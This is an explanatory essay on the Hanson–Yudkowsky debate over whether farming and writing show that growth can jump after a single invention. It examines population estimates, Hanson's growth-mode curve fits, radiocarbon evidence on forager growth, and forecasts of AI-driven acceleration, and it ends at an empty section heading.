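# Whether farming and writing show that growth can jump after a single invention

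## What is the dispute about farming, writing and sudden growth?

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about how abruptly artificial intelligence might transform the world. Part of the argument concerned the invention of farming. They traded posts from June to December on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. The institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast. In 2011 they debated again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, where, by Hanson's account in *Debating Yudkowsky*, the vote moved from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in Hanson's.

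Hanson set out his side in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that human history consists of a few very long periods, which he calls growth modes, in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate. In his account, the change from foraging to farming made growth some 250 times as fast, the change to industry made it about 60 times faster again, and another invention could cause a similar jump.

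Yudkowsky agreed in his reply, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), that farming was a turning point, but he disagreed about why. He argued that a hundred times as many people probably did not do a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing existed. In his view, farming mattered because of what it led to. Surpluses and cities supported full-time specialists, and settled trade led to debt records and then to writing. He calls such a chain, in which one invention makes a different one possible, a cascade.

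Hanson and Yudkowsky both wanted to know what to expect from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. If farming and industry are the right precedents, the whole world economy speeds up. It doubled about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he expected it to double every week to every month after the next jump, though his own speedup factors of 60 to 250 imply a slower range of about three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky distrusted these precedents because farmers and factory owners thought with the same kind of brain as foragers, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would change the mind that does the inventing.

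In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson defended comparing Yudkowsky's scenario to the arrivals of humans, farming and industry because the scenario is a big, sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity, and those arrivals are the last three events with that outcome. He has never treated these precedents as a law of nature.

Economists still draw on this history. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as growth about ten times faster than today's, and considers whether AI could revive the feedback behind past accelerations. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many theoretical models produce growth of 20% a year or more once machines can perform every task. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy accepted that growth has accelerated before, but pointed out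 that few people attribute those accelerations to "a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy".

### Three separate questions

Hanson and Yudkowsky moved freely between three questions: whether growth sped up after people took up farming, whether one invention caused the speed-up, and whether economic output measures what matters about intelligence. Answering yes to one does not commit anyone to answering yes to the others.

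Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about whether growth sped up. Yudkowsky wrote that the pace of history "picked up enormously after agriculture". But their agreement is weak evidence, since neither is an archaeologist and Hanson called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

The case for a single invention is weaker than Hanson's magazine article suggests. "One such innovation led to agriculture", he wrote there, and he ranked it as far more potent than fire, writing or computers. But in a blog post from the same month, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), he called his account "largely agnostic about the specific innovations" behind the big changes. He guessed that people had slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they "finally knew enough" to live off the land near one place. On that account, farming began when slowly accumulated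 knowledge reached a threshold, rather than with a lone breakthrough. The distinction also applies to AI, since a breakthrough might put one laboratory far ahead, while many laboratories could approach a threshold together.

Even if farming did speed up growth, Yudkowsky would still object to how Hanson measures it, and most of their real disagreement is about this. Hanson's account used population and resource use. Yudkowsky, in a post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, said he was after "the optimization velocity of information, not production or growth rates", meaning roughly the speed at which useful knowledge and designs accumulate. He called the underlying process "cumulative optimization". A plainer name is cumulative thought, meaning problem-solving whose results people keep, pass on and build upon. Output can fail to reflect it. Better weapons, for example, take ingenuity to design,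 but if anything they reduce the number of people alive.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the Malthusian economy

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity takes to double. For slow growth, it is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate written as a fraction. A population that grows 0.08% a year therefore doubles in 0.693 / 0.0008, or about 870 years. At that rate, a village of 100 people would gain about one person every twelve years, too slowly for anyone living there to notice. This is close to Hanson's figure for the whole farming era, one doubling every 900 years.

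World product is the value of everything the world's people produce in a year. Economists can add it up for recent decades from national accounts. Nobody kept such accounts in 5000 BC, so estimates for ancient times are based mainly on population, and using population in place of production needs a justification.

The usual one is that the ancient world was a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus: extra output soon became extra people, and income per person stayed near subsistence. A study of German population history, *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, gives the standard equations. Without their terms for random shocks, they are:

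- wages: *w* = α − β*p*
- births: *b* = *c*₁ + γ*w*
- deaths: *d* = *c*₂ − δ*w*

Here *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *p* the logarithm of population, and α the level of technology. The other letters are constants. More people on the same land means lower wages, and higher wages mean more births and fewer deaths. Population stops changing when births equal deaths, and setting *b* = *d* gives *w* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (γ + δ), which does not depend on technology. A better plough makes people richer for a while, but population then grows until the wage is back where it started. The only lasting gain is a larger population, *p* = (α − *w*) / β. If income per person barely changes over the centuries, total output grows roughly in proportion to population, so population can stand in for world product.

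In the same equations, if α rises once and stops, population climbs to a higher level and stops too. Population keeps growing faster only if α keeps rising faster, year after year. Economists call a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate, a level effect. It is easy to confuse with a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

A hypothetical island has 1,000 people, and its population grows 0.08% a year. Someone introduces a better grain, and over the next century the land comes to feed twice as many people. The population rises to double what it would otherwise have been, and then growth returns to 0.08%. This is a level effect. A second island starts out identical and gets no new grain, but its people start regularly trying out and sharing small improvements, and growth rises permanently to 0.16% a year. This is a growth effect. After 870 years, each island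 has about 4,000 people. After 3,500 years, the grain island has about 32,000 and the other about 256,000.

Suppose records survive only from the first century. In that century the grain island grows at nearly 0.8% a year, about five times as fast as the island whose growth has permanently sped up. Anyone judging from those records would wrongly conclude that the grain island was the one with the permanent speedup. Archaeologists who find a burst of population growth after the arrival of farming face the same problem.

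Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that whatever first appeared with farming gave no immediate gain in the number of people it could support, and "only increased the growth rate of that ability". Yudkowsky's hundredfold figure measures how many more people there eventually were, not how fast their number grew, so the figures of 250 and 100 do not conflict. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson counts seven doublings of the economy during the farming era, a 128-fold increase, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on every population figure and still disagree about how much thinking those people did.

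### From the first fields to the first tablets

Farming began much longer before writing than a phrase like "farming led to writing" suggests. The archaeologist Trevor Watkins dates the first cultivation in southwest Asia to around 9500 BC. In *From Pleistocene to Holocene* (2017), he writes that farming became effective there only two thousand or more years later. *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* (2023) dates the region's whole transition from mobile foraging to settled farming and herding to about 13,000 to 7000 BC, and adds that the transition happened independently in many parts of the world.

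| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| First cultivation, southwest Asia | 9500 BC |
| Effective farming, southwest Asia | 7500 BC or later |
| First cities, Mesopotamia | 4000–3000 BC |
| First writing, Mesopotamia | 3350–3000 BC |
| First writing, Egypt | 3250 BC |
| First writing, China | by 1250 BC |
| First writing, Mesoamerica | before AD 1 |
| Woodblock printing, China | AD 600–900 |
| Printing press with movable type, Europe | AD 1450 |
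| Industrial Revolution, Britain | from about AD 1760 |

Not everyone accepts that farming began slowly. Archaeologists once took early plant remains as evidence of a rapid change. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution* (2022), the richer record of recent decades suggests that people may have tended wild plants for thousands of years before domesticated forms appeared, and that the new traits could then take thousands more to become fixed. *When half is more than the whole*, a reassessment of wheat domestication, cites work by Hillman and Davies, which concluded that einkorn, an early wheat, could have been domesticated in 20 to 200 years. Their estimate is of the possible speed, so it does not show how long domestication actually took. Even if wheat was domesticated quickly, most of the gap between farming and writing would remain.

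About 6,000 years passed between the first cultivation and the first written tablets, which is longer than the time from those tablets to today. Measured from effective farming instead, the gap is still around 4,000 years.

These numbers are compatible with Hanson's view, because he uses "sudden" in a relative sense. He calls a transition sudden if it takes much less time than the economy previously needed to double. He allows a few millennia for the move to farming, and the forager economy took a quarter of a million years to double, so 2,000 years of half-farming is quick by comparison. But "invention" is an odd word to use when some eighty generations separated the first sown fields from a working farm economy.

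The dates fit the order of events Yudkowsky proposed, but they limit what writing can explain. In a comment on Hanson's June post, he wrote that people first learn to sow seed, and farmers then multiply, though they are worse fed than their ancestors. Tax collectors take the surplus, governments, cities and specialists follow, and people in cities then invent writing. Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, was among the earliest cities in Mesopotamia and produced the earliest known tablets. But this sequence took 6,000 years, so if growth sped up soon after people began to farm, writing was not the reason.

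Writing also developed in stages. People in southwest Asia counted goods with clay tokens from about 8000 BC, though scholars dispute whether the tokens gave rise to script. Researchers have also traced some of the Uruk signs to designs on engraved seals, the oldest from about 4400 BC, according to the archaeology journal Antiquity (*Rolling back the origins of writing*, 2024). The first tablets are accounts, and the earliest coherent texts date from about 2600 BC. For the first several centuries, people in Mesopotamia therefore used writing mostly to keep track of goods, and they still had to pass on ideas about farming by talking.

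## Where does the claim that farming sped up growth about 250-fold come from?

Hanson's paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (drafted in 1998 and revised in May 2000) estimates that world product doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and every 909 years once they farmed. Dividing the first number by the second gives 246, or roughly 250. The hunting figure is less well supported, with three estimates spread over two million years, compared with about thirty over ten thousand years for the farming figure.

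### How De Long turned people into output

Hanson took most of his data from J. Bradford De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. His population figures, from the economist Michael Kremer, were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 900 million in 1800.

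Income was harder to estimate, because the figures De Long trusted went back only to 1820. Between then and the Second World War, income and population growth had moved closely together. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. A Malthusian would expect this relationship, so De Long used it to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth.

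For example, in De Long's figures a population that barely grows has an income of about $340 a year. Between 4000 and 3000 BC the population doubled from 7 million to 14 million, which is growth of 0.07% a year. Multiplying 0.07 by $1,165 gives about $81, and adding that to $340 gives an income of about $420 in 3000 BC. De Long then estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and he credited modern people with a fourfold gain that ordinary statistics miss. Because he kept 1990 income fixed, this adjustment lowers ancient incomes, taking the $420 down to $113. De Long preferred the adjusted series, and Hanson used it.

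In De Long's series, income per person stays between $89 and $150 from 10,000 BC to 1650, while the population grows more than a hundredfold. Nearly all the growth in ancient world product therefore comes from population growth. The income figures aren't independent evidence, because De Long calculated them from the same population estimates. Population alone gives a doubling time close to Hanson's for farming. Growing from 5 million people in 5000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 takes about five doublings, or one every 980 years.

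De Long found that long-run population estimates mostly agreed, but he warned that this did not make them correct. The one large disagreement was over 5000 BC, for which one author's figure is about eight times everyone else's. That is close to the date when farming takes over in Hanson's model.

### Two million years from three numbers

De Long's table starts in 1,000,000 BC, and its figures for the three dates before 10,000 BC trace back to a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Hanson called these "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates. The first is a world population of about 10,000 around 2,000,000 BC, from a review of genetic evidence by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues. The second is half a million people between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. Only these two estimates and the figure of 4 million people in 10,000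 BC cover the hunting era in his series of 54 points.

The growth rate for the hunting era comes almost directly from the first and last population figures. The population grew from 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, a 400-fold increase. That is about 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Fitting a curve to the whole series gives a similar figure of 224,000 years.

Large errors in the population estimates can have a limited effect on an average over such a long period. If the starting population had been 100,000 rather than 10,000, the hunting-era doubling time would be about 374,000 years, and growth under farming would be about 410 times faster. If the ending population had been 6 million rather than 4 million, the speedup would be about 240. With any of these numbers, growth under farming was hundreds of times faster than the hunting-era average.

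The data provide little evidence about whether hunters multiplied at a steady rate. Hanson cited the finding that genetic evidence "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, but evidence this coarse could not reject many other histories either. Hawks and colleagues set their growth curve from two endpoints, 10,000 people two million years ago and 6 million people 10,000 years ago, as they explain in a passage quoted by BioNumbers, a database of biological figures. An exponential curve can be drawn through any two such points, so theirs does not show that the growth rate was constant.

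In Deevey's discarded figures, the population rises from 3.34 million in 25,000 BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, a rate that would double it every 58,000 years. The farming population grew about 60 times faster than that, not 250. Deevey's numbers are no more reliable than the ones that replaced them, but the 250 compares farmers with an average over two million years, most of which passed before modern humans existed. The last foragers before farming may have multiplied a good deal faster than that average.

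### Fitting the curve

Hanson first tried adding exponential curves together. In such a sum, a small, fast-growing farming economy exists alongside a large, slow-growing hunting one. The farming economy makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, but once it catches up, the total grows at the farming rate. A sum of three curves fitted visibly badly, so Hanson used four. One of them doubled every 58 years and matched no obvious era, and he concluded that it only made the industrial transition more gradual than a simple sum allows.

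He then replaced the sum with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* and *y* are the sizes of the old and new modes. The power *a* controls how abruptly growth switches from the old mode to the new one. When *a* is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When *a* is very large, the total is whichever mode is larger, so growth switches over at once. As *a* falls towards zero, the changeover takes longer.

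Hanson also interpreted the power economically. A power above 1 means the two modes substitute for each other, and a power below 1 means they complement each other. With his fitted value of 2.4 for farming, a hunting economy and a farming economy of a million people each would combine to 1.33 million rather than 2 million, which makes sense if hunters and farmers compete for the same land. His value for industry is 0.094, which he explained by saying that better farming freed workers for industry while industrial technology improved farming.

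| Mode | Doubling time, CES | Became largest, CES | Doubling time, sum | Became largest, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | AD 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 15 years | AD 1903 |
| Average error of the fit | 1.7% | | 1.8% | |

The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well. A single hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising until it reaches infinity at a finite date, fit much worse in Hanson's comparison, with an average error of 10%. He preferred the CES version, and its numbers are the ones others have repeated. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) gives the same three doubling times.

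Hanson revised the paper again in October 2000. A later abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, apparently from that revision, keeps the three modes and the hundredfold speedups but describes the next doubling time as "measured in days, not years" instead of the weeks given in the May version.

In the model, 4856 BC is when the farming mode became as large as the hunting mode, which is why the date falls more than four thousand years after people in southwest Asia began sowing seed. The farming mode had already been doubling every 909 years for a long time, so in 10,000 BC it was about a fiftieth of the size of the hunting mode. Hanson thought this matched the evidence that farming populations had grown exponentially for several thousand years before they became dominant.

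Extended further back, the model gives an absurd result: before about 25,000 BC, the farming mode would have amounted to less than one person. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the model implies the growth behind every later revolution was already under way, though too small to measure, among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. He adds that Hanson did not derive his sum of exponentials from a theory of growth, although it is possible to do so. The curve is best read as a compact description of the data and a poor guide to how a new mode begins.

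### Where inventions come in

Neither the data nor the formula includes inventions. Hanson brought them in with the 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. He started from diminishing returns. Improving one of a tractor's thousands of parts, however much, improves the tractor only a little. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it ought to improve more smoothly than anything else. Output from 1950 to 2003 supports this, since growth was fairly steady and no single technology affected it much.

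Against that background, a 250-fold jump needs a special cause, and he proposed that a few "exceedingly rare" innovations change the growth rate itself. He did not count writing among them. In an earlier essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the programmer Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he also ruled out language, cities, printing presses, steam engines and electricity.

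This ranking comes more from the form of the model than from any study of writing or steam engines. The model gives the whole farming era a single growth rate. If writing had raised growth by, say, half, the model would fit those centuries slightly worse, but the table above would look much the same. A change can count as fundamental only if it is large enough to need a separate curve. Hanson's first model did include one smaller change, the 58-year mode, but he dismissed it as an artefact.

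Finney asked how Hanson could predict that computer technology would push growth quickly into a much faster mode when he had concluded in another paper that no single technology was likely to do so. Hanson's reason there was that the world economy takes so long to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. Part of an answer is in the 2000 paper, where Hanson suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming would have had to wait until there were enough foragers, and industry until there were enough farmers. But then the invention would no longer be the main cause of the jump in growth, because an economy that had reached the right size was going to find it sooner or later.

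Hanson also guessed at what set the industrial mode apart, and his guess is closer to Yudkowsky's view than you would expect from their later argument. He noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. He suggested, "though only weakly", that seeds and artefacts spread from neighbour to neighbour in the older mode, while knowledge spread through networks of specialists in the new one. If so, the second of his two great jumps came from a change in how people pass on knowledge.

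### From two jumps to a forecast

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. In the CES model, farming grew 246 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. He added a third case, in which the hunting economy grew 150 times faster than the maximum size of animal brains, which had doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

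The precision comes from the choice of formula. When he repeated the calculation with the sum of exponentials, which fits nearly as well, the next doubling time was 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, so the longest was about eighty times the shortest. He had already given a wide range when he announced the first version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, expecting a doubling time of between one month and four years.

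| Version | Next doubling time | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 1998 | one month to four years | within 50 years |
| Paper, May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within the next century |
| Essay, 2004 | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month | overdue, or by about 2075 |

The seven-day figure in the 2004 essay seems to depend on an even more distant comparison. There, Hanson counted the expansion of the universe as a growth mode and calculated that animal brains had grown about 300 times faster than the distance between galaxies. Dividing six years by 300 gives about seven days. It is hard to see why the rate at which galaxies move apart would help predict how fast an economy will grow.

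The 2008 range of "a week to a month" has a simpler problem, which is that it seems to combine the starting point from one calculation with the speedup from another. Dividing the article's 15 years by its factors of 60 to 250 gives 3 to 13 weeks. Getting the published range requires starting from 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks. But the factor of 60 comes from dividing farming's 909 years by 15, and dividing by 6.3 instead gives a factor of 144.

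The larger problem is that there are only two jumps to work from. If Hanson is right to treat each jump as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. Counting the step from brains to hunters as a third case raises the chance that the next jump falls within the known range to one in two, but this requires treating the size of the largest animal brain as if it were an early form of economic output.

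The two numbers are also equally consistent with a constant factor and a shrinking one. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* uses the same 250 and 60, but assumes that each jump is about a quarter of the one before, which makes the next one 15. Growth would still be astonishing, but the economy would double every year rather than every few weeks as in Hanson's forecast.

The two cases support a more modest claim. If Hanson's estimates are roughly right, the growth rate has risen by a large factor at least twice, so growth that has been steady for a long time may not stay steady. Someone extrapolating from the farming era in 1600 would have been badly wrong by 1900. Hanson's wording in the papers is often similarly cautious. He wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, and only if faster modes are possible at all.

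### The forecast against growth since 2000

Hanson calculated several dates for the next transition. The CES model put it in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming had. Both dates had passed when he revised the paper. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. The sum of exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Dates spread over two centuries are difficult to refute, so the absence of a new mode since 2000 counts only slightly against them.

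One prediction of the CES model can already be checked. In the model, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition in 2000, and growth was rising from a doubling every 15 years to one every 6.3 years, or 11% a year. The formula implies growth of about 5% in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, when the old and new modes were to be equal in size. World product should therefore have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019.

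World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion, according to Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked. That is growth of about 3.7% a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson, because De Long's preferred series adjusts for new kinds of goods and ordinary statistics do not. In the 1990s that adjustment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. If it kept adding as much, world product grew about 2.3-fold, still well short of 2.7-fold.

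The sum of exponentials, which Hanson liked less, has done better. It implies growth of about 2.4-fold over the same years. It also did better when Hanson fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for 2000 with what happened. World product grew 37-fold over the century, and the sum of exponentials had predicted 35-fold. The CES model had predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the industrial transition around 2060. Hanson concluded that such models predict growth rates better than timing, since the CES model's estimate of the final industrial doubling time had hardly moved, from 6.4 years to 6.3.

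But the world has never sustained that final rate, and it does not seem to be getting closer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the acceleration of growth has reversed over the last 50 years. In the richest economies, output per person has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, according to an Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth. The forecast of a doubling every week or two starts from the 6.3-year doubling time. Dividing the actual doubling time of 19 years by Hanson's 60 to 250 instead gives between 4 and 17 weeks, which still assumes that the next jump will be the same size as the last two.

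## Did farming raise the growth rate, or only the number of people land could feed?

Hanson's farmers doubled in number every 909 years, or grew about 0.076% a year. That rate comes from estimates of how many people were alive thousands of years before the first census. Archaeologists can also estimate prehistoric growth by counting radiocarbon dates. By that method, forager populations in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew about half as fast as Hanson's farmers, rather than 250 times more slowly, as Hanson's figures have it.

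That doesn't settle whether farming sped up growth. Those foragers lived through a warming climate on a continent that people had only recently reached, and there is good evidence that populations surged when farming arrived in a region. But several of the surges levelled off or reversed, as you would expect if farming raised the carrying capacity (the number of people that land can support with a given technology) and growth then fell back to its old rate.

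### Guesses copied from guesses

Hanson took his population figures from De Long, who took them from Kremer. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace Kremer's sources. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The book is probably a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reports that Kremer relied mainly on that atlas, whose main estimates begin in 400 BC.

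Newberry reviewed six datasets of world population and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". McEvedy and Jones estimated the population before 10,000 BC partly from the density of living gorillas, and joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". Later authors mostly made small changes to earlier estimates. HYDE, the database Newberry thought best, is almost identical to McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas for dates before the twentieth century. The agreement De Long found between long-run estimates is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right.

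During the 2008 debate, Michael Vassar commented on the blog Overcoming Bias that the numbers behind Hanson's jump were "basically worthless". He said that historians could not agree on the population of the Americas in 1491 to within a factor of ten, and that standard sources differed by 40% on the population of present-day Afghanistan. Hanson replied that he did not know the details of the estimates, but that "even a factor of three would be relatively unimportant here".

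Hanson was right about his own comparison, which a threefold error in the population increase would not change. In Kremer's figures, the population grew 34-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1, or 0.071% a year. If the true increase was a third of that, the rate was 0.049%, and if it was three times as large, the rate was 0.093%. All three rates are more than 150 times the 0.0003% a year that Hanson gives for hunters, averaged over two million years. But a threefold error matters a great deal when comparing farmers with foragers who lived at the same time, because their growth rates may differ by only a factor of two.

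The acceleration in Kremer's population series depends on one guess, the figure for 5000 BC. Kremer has the population growing from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC, or 0.0045% a year. Growth then rises about sixteenfold. Replacing the 5 million with the one outlying estimate De Long noted, about 40 million, makes growth 0.046% a year before 5000 BC and 0.029% afterwards, so it slows. The outlying estimate may well be wrong. Average growth over the whole ten thousand years is 0.037% a year with either figure.

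### Counting people by what they left behind

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate, until they die. A laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, bone or seeds from how much carbon-14 remains. The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert the measurement into calendar years. The result is a range of possible years, some more likely than others.

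To estimate population, archaeologists collect all the radiocarbon dates from a region, each of which is a range of years, and add the ranges together to form a curve. If people leave roughly the same amount of datable material per head in every century, the number of dates doubles when the population doubles. The curve therefore shows relative changes in population, but not how many people there were.

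The raw curve exaggerates growth, because older remains have had longer to rot or wash away. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, corrected for this with a formula in which the amount of surviving material is proportional to

(*t* + 2,176)^(−1.39)

where *t* is its age in years. By this formula, remains from 6,000 years ago are about 2.4 times as likely to survive as remains from 13,000 years ago. Dividing the curve by the formula lowers the estimated growth rate over that period from 0.053% to 0.041% a year.

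Calibration causes a different error. When the calibration curve changes quickly, dates pile up in particular centuries and look like a population boom. Zahid and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew random dates from a smoothly growing population, turned them into imitation laboratory measurements with realistic errors, calibrated them and added them up. Large spikes in the real data around 9,500 and 12,700 years ago fell where the simulated curves also varied widely, so they may be artefacts. Many other rises and falls were too large for calibration to explain.

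The main sample had 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, excluding 86 with measurement errors above 300 years. People there lived by foraging from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, and their numbers grew by 0.041% a year, give or take 0.003 percentage points. At that rate, a population doubles about every 1,700 years and grows about 18-fold over 7,000 years. The population was within a factor of 1.5 of this trend about 90% of the time, but over single centuries it often grew or shrank more than ten times as fast as the trend.

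Zahid and colleagues compared this rate with published rates from other continents. European societies that were farming or adopting it had grown at the same rate, within the margin of error. North America as a whole grew by an estimated 0.05% a year over a period that includes the start of farming there, with no lasting change in the rate. The team concluded that farming had no direct link to faster long-term growth.

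| Population | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hunters | from 2,000,000 BC | 0.0003% | 224,000 years |
| Foragers, Wyoming and Colorado | 13,000–6,000 years ago | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| Foragers, Australia | last 5,000 years | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Early farmers, Europe | during and after the change to farming | about 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Hanson's farmers | from about 5000 BC | 0.076% | 909 years |

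To check their method, Zahid and colleagues also calculated growth from estimates of world population and got 0.043% a year. They treated those estimates as completely independent evidence. The estimates are independent of radiocarbon, but they come from HYDE, so they have the same weaknesses as the figures Hanson used.

A small change in the number of children per woman would turn one of these growth rates into another. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, with death rates like those of recent foragers, a population would grow 0.04% a year if women had 4.11 children on average. If they had 4.15, it would grow 0.08% a year, slightly faster than Hanson's farmers. The difference between the foragers of Wyoming and the farmers in Hanson's model is therefore about one extra child for every 25 women.

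### What the forager rate measures

Births and deaths are unlikely to stay that close for thousands of years by chance, particularly because foragers can multiply much faster. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected growth rates for five forager groups that researchers had studied directly. The Dobe !Kung of southern Africa grew 0.26% a year, and the other four grew between 1.4% and 2%. At 1% a year, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years. That never happened, so populations must have repeatedly grown and crashed, or stopped growing when they reached a limit.

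Tax records show that the Sámi population of northern Norway and Finland grew 1–3% a year for a time and then fell sharply in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when most Sámi still lived by hunting and gathering. War caused the decline in some communities in 1577–1590. A major crash between 1645 and 1655 followed rapid growth, and Sámi communities complained at the time of hunger and a shortage of game.

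Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such cycles. They simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and added realistic errors. The resulting curve showed only the long-run average population, not the cycles. In their view, that average depends on how much food the environment provides, so a forager population cannot keep growing for thousands of years unless the environment becomes more productive.

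If they are right, the 0.041% growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado is roughly the rate at which the land's carrying capacity rose, not the rate at which foragers naturally increase. The period begins near the end of the last ice age, and a warmer climate could have let the land feed more people century after century. The foragers' numbers may have been rising toward a higher limit, as the farmers' might have been.

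The region was also fairly new to people 13,000 years ago, and newcomers to empty land can multiply quickly. But that can't explain the whole trend, because a population growing at 1% a year increases a thousandfold in about 700 years. The Australian figure is harder to explain with either argument, because people had lived there for tens of thousands of years and most of the warming after the ice age was over by the time the 5,000-year record begins. However, Zahid and colleagues had no margin of error for Australia, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure heavily.

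Radiocarbon dates are also less reliable when people change how they live. Suppose farmers leave three times as much datable material per head as foragers, and a region switches to farming over 500 years. The number of dates would then grow 0.22% a year even if the population stayed the same. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted for this kind of reason that the method could detect a change in growth across such a transition. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the dates are almost useless for deciding whether growth accelerated steadily or in jumps. Correcting this particular error would not support Hanson's figure, though, because the error makes farming populations seem to grow faster than they did.

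The forager rate cannot apply to most of human history. Zahid and colleagues started from about a billion people in 1800, worked backwards at 0.04% a year, and reached an implausibly small handful of people around 50,000 years ago. Average growth before then must have been much slower, so growth did speed up at some point, but it could have done so before farming. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites an estimate of 0.001–0.003% a year for the Pleistocene, the long ice-age era that ended about 12,000 years ago. The size of the jump depends heavily on which foragers you compare with Hanson's farmers. It is about 250-fold against Hanson's two-million-year average, 25- to 76-fold against the Pleistocene estimate, and about twofold against the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado.

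Genetic studies of living people give different dates for when population growth sped up. Researchers can estimate past population sizes from today's genetic variation because more of it tends to date from periods when there were more people. One analysis described in the same article found that a long decline in the human population began to reverse between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago, well before anyone farmed. Zahid and colleagues cite another that also puts the major expansions before farming. But the study most favourable to Hanson, by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, found that populations grew five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier forager expansions. Newberry cites it in support of a jump, but thought that such methods were not yet good enough to estimate world population.

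### The evidence for a farming boom

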